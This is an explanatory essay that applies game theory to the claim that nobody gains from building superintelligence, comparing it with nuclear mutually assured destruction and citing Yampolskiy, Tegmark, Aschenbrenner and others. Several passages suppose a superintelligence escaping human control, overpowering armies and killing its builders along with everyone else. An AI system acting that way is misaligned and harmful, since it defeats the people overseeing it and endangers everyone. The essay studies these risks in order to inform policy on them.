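# The claim that nobody gains from building superintelligence, compared with mutually assured destruction

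## The claim that everyone loses, and the game theory needed to test it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though leading AI companies are working towards it. Some researchers think its makers could not keep it under control. Loss of control here means any outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop a superintelligence, including human extinction. These researchers conclude that whoever builds superintelligence loses along with everyone else, so every government, company and public does best by refusing.

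People who claim that nobody gains from building superintelligence often compare the situation to mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first. Neither attacks, because attacking would be suicidal. If building superintelligence is suicidal too, perhaps rivals will refrain from it for the same selfish reason. This would be welcome because it wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Whether rivals would refrain depends on what each stands to gain or lose given what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can be used to test this.

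### What Yampolskiy and Tegmark argue

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the earliest AI safety researchers, said in an April 2026 interview on the podcast Triggernometry that once AI becomes general and then superintelligent, "you have a weapon of mutually assured destruction" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). He said it does not matter who creates it, because the outcome is the same if the creators cannot control it. In a September interview on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that leaders who want to keep power, whether in Beijing or Washington, should not build superintelligence, because something more capable than all humans combined would leave neither side in charge.

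"This AGI race isn't an arms race; it's a suicide race," said Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a lower bar than superintelligence. Tegmark expects it to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In his suicide race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, so the winner doesn't come out ahead of the loser as it would in an arms race.

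Set out in steps, the argument needs something like the following premises:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence will fail to keep control of it.
2. Loss of control is as bad for the builder as for everyone else.
3. Every player, whether a government, a company or a public, prefers a world without superintelligence to a world after loss of control.
4. Every player knows all of this.
5. Players do what they believe is best for themselves.

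Conclusion: no player builds superintelligence.

Most of the weight rests on two of these: that control will fail, and that the players know it will.

Yampolskiy argues that control will fail partly by comparing a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would have to run forever without one serious mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever tampered with it, and he does not think any complex software can do that. He also argues that nobody can verify that a superintelligence's inventions will be harmless, because nobody can list in advance what a system capable of new physics will invent. The developers of a flight-booking program, by contrast, can list the ways it might go wrong and test for each of them. When his September interviewer asked about his estimate of a more than 99% chance of extinction, Yampolskiy answered that he was using the number to express an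 impossibility, as he would if someone wanted his odds on a perpetual motion machine.

This is a good argument against anyone who promises a guarantee, but a weaker one for the certainty of disaster. Getting from "nobody can guarantee control forever" to "control will fail" requires the further premise that a single lapse can't be repaired, and Yampolskiy himself said in April only that one mistake "could be the last one." A ruler who cares mainly about the next ten years might also accept that control must fail eventually but hope it won't happen in their lifetime.

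The possible results of losing control also vary more than "the same outcome" suggests. Yampolskiy counts people ending up as well-kept pets among the better possibilities, and he thinks some of the others would be worse than extinction. This variation does little harm to his argument as long as the players consider the whole gamble worse than doing without superintelligence, but a few do not. In the remarks that Nextgov reported, Tegmark named the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who regards AGI as the next step in evolution, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has written with enthusiasm that it is uncontrollable. Telling such people that humans will lose control gives them no reason to stop, though Tegmark describes them as a small minority.

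The remaining premise is about knowledge, and Yampolskiy states it conditionally. In *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, the blogger shanzson quotes him as saying that rival countries would not build superintelligence either if they understood the argument. In the same remarks he says the job of convincing everyone with power over the technology is unfinished, which seems right. In the April interview he summarized the AI companies' reply, which is that AI will help with the safety research or that the problem may turn out to be easier than people think. People who believe this think control has a fair chance of succeeding, rather than knowing it will fail, so they may choose to build without being suicidal.

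### "If we don't build it, they will"

Yampolskiy and Tegmark are answering an older argument that if responsible people decline to build superintelligence, somebody worse will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, like the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because the new systems would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He also thinks a dictator who had them could make his rule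 permanent. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", since a country that broke it could gain too much too fast, and concludes that the United States must win the race to superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner still expects extreme safety risks, including loss of control, and they are one of his main reasons for wanting a lead of two years over China instead of two months. The leader could then stop for six months at a critical point to work on safety. He and Yampolskiy therefore disagree first about whether control is technically possible, and only then about strategy. A two-year lead doesn't help if control is impossible, but if control is only very hard, the lead might be what makes it succeed, and then it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first.

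Yampolskiy has called the argument that others will build superintelligence anyway the dumbest ever, and likened it to killing all your friends because someone else might do it. Konstantin Kisin, a co-host of the April interview, objected that even if the final danger is 99%, AI will become a powerful weapon on the way there, and adversaries who have it first could use it to dominate everyone else. Yampolskiy granted this for AI that is still a tool below human level, adding only that the advantage would be very short-lived. This concession means that rivals have ordinary military reasons to race almost all the way, and must then stop short of a line whose position nobody knows exactly.

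Yampolskiy also gave an example that fits his opponents' reasoning rather well. Elon Musk used to warn about AI and paid for safety research, and now develops frontier models himself. On Yampolskiy's account, Musk saw that he was failing to stop superintelligence and that other, perhaps less capable people would create it, so it might as well be his project. Musk could reason this way and still believe in the danger, as long as he thought somebody would build it whatever he did.

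### Two players, two choices

The simplest way to test that reasoning is to imagine two players who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each can build superintelligence or halt, which means not building it. In the usual terms of game theory, halting is cooperating and building is defecting.

The four payoffs have traditional names. A player gets the reward (R) if both halt, the temptation (T) if it builds while the other halts, the sucker's payoff (S) if it halts while the other builds, and the punishment (P) if both build.

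| Own choice | Other halts | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | R | S |
| Build | T | P |

A payoff stands for everything the player cares about, safety and power included. For now only the order of the four matters.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Building is dominant if T is greater than R and P is greater than S. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A mutual halt is an equilibrium if T is no greater than R, because then neither player gains by breaking it. Mutual building is an equilibrium if S is no greater than P.

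### Four games

In the matrices below, 4 marks a player's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is for the player choosing the row, and the second is for the player choosing the column.

The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S.

| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Build | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. In the superintelligence version, building is the dominant strategy and mutual building is the only equilibrium, even though both players prefer a mutual halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's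 *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that to see that defecting is best, a player needs to know only its own payoffs, and not what its rival wants or believes. Aschenbrenner's picture of the race comes close to this game, because a country that kept a treaty would always be tempted to break it and would always fear being the only one still keeping it.

Exchange the two best outcomes and the game becomes a stag hunt, for instance with the order R > T > P > S.

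| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Build | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each should hunt whichever animal he expects the other to hunt. With these payoffs, mutual halt and mutual building are both equilibria. Both players prefer the halt but may fail to reach it. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012), a study of how these games play out on networks, attributes the failure to "fear" that the other player will defect. Neither dominance nor greed explains it. Because each player's best choice depends on the other's, a player that knows its own payoffs must still estimate what its rival will do.

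Now exchange the two worst outcomes of the stag hunt. This gives a harmony game, with the order R > T > S > P. (R > S > T > P also counts as one.)

| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Build | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If halting is each country's best choice whatever the other does, a mutual halt is the only equilibrium, and neither has to trust the other. Building superintelligence could have this structure if each additional project added enough danger of its own. A country would then choose not to start a project even if its rival continued, because a second project would leave it worse off.

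Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S, which is the prisoner's dilemma with the two middle outcomes exchanged.

| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Build | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both also prefer mutual building to a mutual halt. Two governments might be in this position if they were confident they could control superintelligence and expected large benefits from it, so they would have no reason to sign a treaty to halt.

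Which game the players are in depends on how they value the outcomes as well as on physical facts. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, modelled large populations whose members could drift from one kind of game to another. Populations with identical material payoffs ended up in different games depending on how they weighed losses, some in cooperative coordination games and some in the prisoner's dilemma. The model concerns social norms, not states or AI, but it still illustrates how two governments could agree on every technical fact about superintelligence and rank the four outcomes differently.

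### Nobody benefits, nobody has a reason to build, not building is stable

These games show the difference between three claims that people often confuse. The first is that nobody benefits from building, meaning that if anyone builds, everyone ends up worse off than under a mutual halt. The second is that nobody has a reason to build, because halting is best whatever the others do. The third is that a mutual halt is stable, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium.

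| Game | Nobody benefits | Nobody has a reason to build | Not building is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | No |
| Stag hunt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmony game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |

The stag hunt is the difficult case because nobody benefits from building, yet a player who expects its rival to build does better by building too. In his September interview with The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy advises rulers who want to keep power not to build, which sounds like a harmony game. His description of the AI companies a little earlier in the interview is much closer to a stag hunt. He says a company that stops alone gets replaced while the others carry on, so it gains nothing by stopping, and "everyone has to stop at the same time."

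Suppose both players know that control is sure to fail. Let a mutual halt be worth 0 to each player and loss of control −9, though any negative number would work.

| | Halt | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| Build | −9, −9 | −9, −9 |

Halting is never worse than building in this game, and it is better if the other player halts. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. A player who sees even a small chance that its rival will halt should therefore halt too, which is nearly what Yampolskiy wants. But if the rival is certain to build, halting and building are equally bad, because everyone loses either way. Mutual building is therefore still an equilibrium, though a weak one, because neither player gains by being the only one to halt.

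A tie like this breaks if a player thinks there is any chance that the first superintelligence will stay under control, and would rather own it than be at the mercy of whoever does. Building then becomes the better response to a rival who is sure to build, unless the second project adds enough danger to outweigh the possible benefit of owning a controlled superintelligence.

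## How mutually assured destruction deters, and what building superintelligence shares with it

Nuclear deterrence, when it works, prevents an attack by ensuring that attacking would leave the attacker worse off than keeping the peace. Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that the United States needed a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise attack. He called this assured destruction. An attack would then mean "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor," for its whole society as well as its armed forces. Strategists call such retaliation, by forces that survive a first attack, a second strike.

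Fear of retaliation could hold Soviet leaders back from a surprise attack in 1967 only if they expected that enough American weapons would survive, that somebody would then fire them, and that the result would be worse than continued peace. The third was easy to believe. By McNamara's count, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them landing on the Soviet Union would have destroyed over a third of its population and half its industry. It was harder to be sure that the weapons would survive and that somebody would fire them.

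### Weapons that survive and threats that people believe

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if they can still strike back afterwards. Many people in the 1950s thought that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent a war. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, claimed that even a country with ten thousand warheads and missiles would be mad to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have around a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, even if each stood at a separate base in a very strong shelter. Comparing the two arsenals before a war can therefore be very misleading.

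He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study all six in advance and choose when to strike. A country therefore has to keep working and paying to maintain deterrence. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers.

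Deterrence also requires a leader willing to use the weapons that survive an attack. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, retaliation can't bring anyone back, and a leader might reasonably prefer to save what is left. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, made this point in 1960, in a passage quoted in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). Kahn wrote that a president whose anger abated for long enough would see that revenge may make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. An attacker who expects to face such a president has less to fear, which is why McNamara insisted that an aggressor must believe America has the will to retaliate as well as the weapons.

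The economist Thomas Schelling looked for threats that people would believe even though nobody would want to carry them out. In *The strategy of conflict* (1980; first edition 1960), he gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But if the first rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other may well start rowing. Governments create a similar risk when they move troops or bring new weapons into a crisis, because neither side fully controls what happens next. Orders go astray, subordinates panic, and warnings turn out to be false. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, where nobody can tell how much the next step adds to the risk of slipping. A small chance of a war that nobody wants can deter an opponent who would dismiss a threat of deliberate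 war as a bluff.

### The decision to strike

A game in which each side chooses to strike or refrain illustrates the effect of these conditions. If both refrain, each gets 0. If one side strikes first, it destroys some of its rival's weapons, so it suffers a weakened retaliation (−2), while the victim suffers the most (−5). If both strike, each destroys some of the weapons the other would have used, so each gets −4.

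| | Refrain | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, so this is a stag hunt. Each side does better to refrain if the other refrains (0 instead of −2) and to strike if the other strikes (−4 instead of −5), so peace and war are both equilibria.

Whether striking first is the better choice depends on q, the probability that the rival strikes. Refraining is worth −5q on average, and striking is worth −2(1 − q) − 4q, or −2 − 2q, so refraining is better as long as q is below two-thirds. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, called this threshold the critical risk in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He used the idea to show how a new weapon can make its owner less safe. His example was a plan to put easily destroyed American missiles in Europe. They would do little to weaken a Soviet first strike, because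 the strike would destroy them, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets. If the Soviet payoff from suffering a first strike fell from −5 to −8, say, the Soviet critical risk would drop from two-thirds to one-third, so a much weaker suspicion of an American attack would make striking first look sensible.

In a stag hunt, fear alone can start the war. Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper, Schelling asked whether such fears would reinforce each other even between rational players. He gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 for a simultaneous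 attack, which is another stag hunt. He then supposed that each side had some known probability of attacking irrationally.

If that probability is 20% on both sides, trusting in peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both keep the peace. At 80%, attacking is worth 0.1 and trusting in peace only 0.04, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at 50%, and as long as both sides are below that, neither needs to worry about what the other fears.

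Fear builds on itself when each side relies on a warning system that can mistake seagulls for bombers or dismiss real bombers as seagulls. A side that is more afraid of attack will retaliate on less evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to require less evidence too.

Better-protected weapons remove much of this danger. If a first strike can't destroy any of the rival's weapons, the attacker suffers full retaliation and nobody gains by going first.

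| | Refrain | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −5, −5 |
| Strike | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

This is the matrix that Yampolskiy's argument produced when control was sure to fail, with −5 in place of −9. It is only a weak harmony game, because a side certain to face an attack gets −5 whatever it does. Ellsberg suggested breaking the tie by making the Soviets fear annihilation if they struck first, while letting them know that America would spare their cities if war began some other way. Refraining would then be best for them whatever America did.

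At the other extreme, a first strike might destroy every weapon the rival had. The attacker would then suffer no retaliation and could even gain from attacking (+1, say, instead of −2), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a gun duel in an old Western, where a gunman escapes unharmed if he shoots first and otherwise has little hope of surviving. The bombs are equally destructive in all three games, which differ in how many of them would survive a first strike.

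### The decision to build

In the game described so far, both sides already have their weapons. Deciding whether to build them is a different game. Suppose an arsenal costs 1, and a country with the only arsenal can extract 3 from its rival.

| | Stay unarmed | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unarmed | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| Arm | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up paying for arsenals that cancel out.

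Both arsenals kept growing while deterrence held. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the 1968 budget, McNamara put Soviet intercontinental missiles at 310 to 364 in 1966 and expected 660 to 1,000 by 1971. The American number was to rise from 934 to 1,045. He also recommended new missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, so that enough would get through if the Soviets built heavy missile defences. "What an insane road we are both following," he said in June 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2021). That month he also lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch on why missile defences were destabilizing. The archive says that neither superpower wanted to be in an inferior position and both sought an advantage.

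One explanation is that each side's weapons provoked the other's. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) says the best definition of this pattern comes from McNamara's September 1967 speech. Critics of new American weapons often infer that if the United States holds back, others will too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, objects that this account goes mostly unchallenged because few people know the history. The prisoner's dilemma partly supports the institute, because a country that does best by arming whatever its rival does has no reason to match its rival's restraint.

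Deterrence was another reason to build nuclear weapons. Schelling noticed that the risk of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles, since a side with only a few could lose nearly all of them at once. Wohlstetter thought abolition would be the hardest agreement to inspect, because a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by hiding even a few weapons. MAD therefore works only between countries that have already built the weapons, and up to a point it works better if they have many.

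If Yampolskiy and Tegmark are right that control must fail, building superintelligence resembles striking more than arming, at least in its payoffs. If a superintelligence can escape as soon as it exists, building it has the same effect as using it, and the builder suffers with everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that control must fail. It starts from the beliefs of people who want to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a system that could overpower the world's armies could also destroy its owner if it escaped. Rivals might start a war to stop the project, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore think each state would prefer not to build if it could trust the other not to, which makes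 the race a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma.

But building superintelligence resembles launching a nuclear strike only if the builders risk losing control of it. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, argued that if people did control an AGI, MAD would not be enough to avert catastrophe. A belligerent state could use its AGI to wreck a rival's economy or disrupt its power grids. Building AGI would then look like acquiring a war-winning weapon, and that prospect starts arms races.

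In practice, building superintelligence also resembles an arms build-up. Companies and governments would approach it through many separate steps, most of them useful for something else, and none would have to look like an attack. A nuclear power can build, test and parade its weapons without using them, but the builders of superintelligence would have to stop before they or their rivals could see what the finished system does. Both superpowers carried on at the comparable stage of the nuclear arms race.

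### What decades without a nuclear war can show

No country has used nuclear weapons against another nuclear power since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Deterrence would explain this, but so would a lack of desire to attack. In *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, Ellsberg denies that deterring or answering a surprise attack was ever the main purpose of American nuclear plans, and calls that official rationale "a deliberate deception." If he is right, the peace lasted while American forces were designed for much more than retaliation, which makes it harder to say what kept the peace.

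Deterrence also came close to failing. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had lost contact with Moscow. An officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, but that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

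On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Deterrence theory is about deliberate attacks, and neither of these would have been deliberate. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that measures that protect a retaliatory force, such as high alert and dispersal, also make an unintended war somewhat more likely. Some precautions both protect the force and reduce that risk. Under the "fail-safe" procedure of the time, American bombers could take off on an uncertain warning but would turn back unless they received a specific order to go on, so a radio failure could not lead a crew to attack by mistake. Wohlstetter approved of this but thought governments could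 still misjudge each other.

It is unclear how much of the long peace was luck. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, there would still have been about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 5% a year, the chance would have been about 2%. The record is good evidence against a very high risk, but weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which would still be alarming. The near misses don't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how many further safeguards stood between them and a war. For example, if Petrov had reported the warning as real, his superiors might still have disbelieved the satellites.

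### Punishment by a rival and punishment by the act

Under MAD a rival does the punishing. If Yampolskiy and Tegmark are right, building superintelligence brings its own punishment.

| | Nuclear attack under MAD | Building a superintelligence that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| What does the harm | The rival's weapons | The superintelligence |
| Who chooses to inflict it | The rival's leaders | No person |
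| What a player must believe to hold back | Enough weapons will survive, and someone will fire them | Control is too likely to fail |
| Who can make the harm more certain | The rival, by protecting its weapons | No obvious candidate |

The main advantage of the superintelligence argument is that nobody has to make a credible threat. If everyone knew that control would fail, deterrence would not depend on a president giving the order to retaliate before his anger cools, as it does in Kahn's example. It would also be cheaper and much less unpleasant to maintain than nuclear deterrence, since nobody would have to keep submarines at sea and no government would have to be ready to kill millions of people in revenge.

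Deterrence depends on belief in both cases, but the beliefs are about different things. The Soviets had tested their own hydrogen bombs and knew, without McNamara telling them, what 400 would do to a country. They could doubt only how many American weapons would survive a Soviet attack and whether anyone would use them. Someone considering building superintelligence has to judge whether engineers can control a kind of system that has never existed. Much of the advice will come from the builder's own engineers, who may be more optimistic than anyone else the builder could ask.

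A builder can also try to reduce the punishment. American nuclear planners used the term "damage limiting" for reducing the harm an enemy could do, through measures such as missile defences, shelters and attacks on its weapons. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara rejected trying to keep American deaths very low in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, because he thought it would be very expensive and probably infeasible. The Soviets could respond to American defences by improving their missiles. Research on controlling superintelligence is a kind of damage limiting, but no rival is working to restore the danger. A company that believes it has halved the risk has less reason to hold back, even if it is wrong.

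The punishment doesn't have to be certain in either case. Schelling reckoned that imposing a 1% risk of enormous disaster every week was somewhat like doing 1% of the damage every week. To illustrate such a threat, he imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it stops at the wrong place. The owner tells the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy gives in. A builder who doubts that control will succeed also risks disaster, but the rival can't end that risk by giving in, and if control does succeed, the builder owns a superintelligence. A state that refuses to build has nothing like a second strike to threaten the builder with.

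### Kahn's doomsday machine

Nuclear strategy has a well-known imaginary example of a punishment that nobody has to choose to inflict. In a 1960 passage, which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn supposed that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. Ellsberg recalls that Stanley Kubrick took the idea from Kahn for his film *Dr. Strangelove*.

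Kahn's machine would make the threat of retaliation credible, because no president would have time to reconsider. According to John Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine is frightening and inexorable, but Kahn ruled it out because nobody could control it well enough. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and too automatically. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and request one, and was surprised that people rejected it so unanimously. He thought most decision-makers would sooner surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack than build one.

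An uncontrollable superintelligence would have the same two defects, since it could kill its owners along with everyone else and nobody could call it off. Kahn also described a Homicide Pact Machine, under which each country would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. He thought its major advantage was that nobody would be "killed with his own equipment," because practical people prefer being killed by the other side. If he was right, Yampolskiy's argument may have an emotional force beyond the payoffs, since a leader who would risk a war that kills millions of citizens might still recoil from having his own machine kill them.

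But Kahn's machine is harmless until somebody attacks. A country could build one and live with it for decades, whereas finishing a superintelligence may set it off. The doomsday machine is also meant to frighten a rival, so the rival has to know about it. In Kubrick's film, the Soviets install theirs before telling anyone, and a single American bomber triggers it. With superintelligence, the builder has to understand the danger to be deterred.

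On this point, a fear from before the first atomic test is a closer comparison than mutually assured destruction. Some physicists worried that the explosion itself might destroy the atmosphere and kill everyone, with no enemy involved. Katzke and Futerman recall that one of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." The physicists calculated that the danger was negligible and went ahead, but nobody can yet do a calculation like that for superintelligence.

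The doomsday machine differs most from superintelligence in that it is useful only for deterrence. Apart from moral and political objections, Kahn's main explanation for why neither superpower would build one was that both already had a great deal and the Soviets expected to get much more without running excessive risks. A superintelligence that stayed under control could make its owner richer and stronger than any rival, so even a country with a great deal to lose might think building one was worth the gamble, particularly if it expected a rival to gamble first.

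## What governments, companies and publics stand to gain or lose

No government, company or public gains if a superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone. But almost anyone who builds one would be gambling that they can keep control of it and own the most useful machine in history. A president, a company founder and a cancer patient would see that gamble differently, because each stands to gain something different.

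### What a government would win

A government would mainly stand to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide one and wants the United States to get it first. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would provide this advantage, but conclude that racing to build it would be self-defeating.

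An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it makes nuclear retaliation ineffective. A rival that expected superintelligence to do this would have a strong reason to attack before the builders finished it. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war stayed limited. Attacking would be very dangerous, but waiting could mean losing its independence for good. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

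A government could escape this danger if its rivals didn't realize what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and it would have little reason to race either. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard because the data centres are so large and rivals could try to bribe or persuade so many people. Rivals might also hold off if they expected to win, but they would expect that only in a close race. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a two-year lead to stop for six months and work on safety, because a lead long enough to allow the pause may also be long enough to make China consider an attack. Spies could shorten the lead by stealing the system, but if security is too good for that, rivals have more reason to use force.

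Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence is more likely, and would have worse consequences, if the advantage it gives is decisive, though they don't estimate the probability. A superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research, to get so far ahead of other countries' AI. Methods that controlled one month's version might then fail on the next month's. A government in a race would have little time to find better methods and would be constantly tempted to move its researchers from safety to speeding up development.

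Even if a superintelligence stays under control, the people controlling it, such as a company head or a few security officials, would have the same advantage over the rest of their country that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman count this as a reason for the United States not to race, since winning could end the democracy that the racers wanted to protect. But the prospect of such power may do little to deter the people who decide whether to race, and could even attract a president, because they may expect to be in charge afterwards.

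A government that cares only about survival might also choose to build superintelligence. In a hypothetical example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, building is the smaller risk. They would hold back if they thought China had only a 5% chance of building it.

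### Doubts about the decisive advantage

The winner might not get a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI may improve in many small steps. A country at step 30 might dominate a country at step 15 but not one at step 29, so the winner would need a long lead. That lead would be hard to keep, because a rival could steal the leading model, train a cheaper one on its answers, or sabotage the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level means being able to keep out the best-resourced states. Military strength may also depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and AI may not speed up their production as much as their design.

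AI that rapidly improved itself might still give one country a long lead. But faster progress makes loss of control more likely, and if control is lost, no country has the advantage. Even if the winner's engineers had learned to make AI do what they intend, the winner would not necessarily be safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the AI's owners could misuse it or provoke a preventive war, and that people could gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so.

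They illustrate the effect of these doubts with a series of matrices. In the first, racing to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Don't race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first adjustment lowers the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the added danger of catastrophe. Neither country has a reason to stop racing, since 1 is still better than the 0 it would get by stopping alone. The second adjustment lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the advantage may not be decisive.

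| | Don't race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country whose rival isn't racing now gets 3 whether or not it races, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They are right that it is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The reverse was true in the game where control was sure to fail, because any hope of a mutual halt was reason enough to halt.

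Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the game into a stag hunt by raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because cooperation could make war less likely. They apply the danger of catastrophe only to mutual racing, although a country that races alone can lose control too. Counting that risk would be a less optimistic change, and if it lowered the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 2, the game would be a stag hunt even with mutual restraint left at 3.

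The same doubts should make losing the race less frightening, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote, yet a country that holds back alone still gets 0 in every matrix. If it got more than the 1 it gets when both race, holding back would be the better response even to a rival that raced. With racing alone at 2, the result would be a harmony game. They warn against putting much weight on the specific numbers, which is good advice because such small changes produce a different game.

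### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage is about whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. A country that could still destroy Washington or Beijing would not be at anyone's mercy, even if it were far behind in AI.

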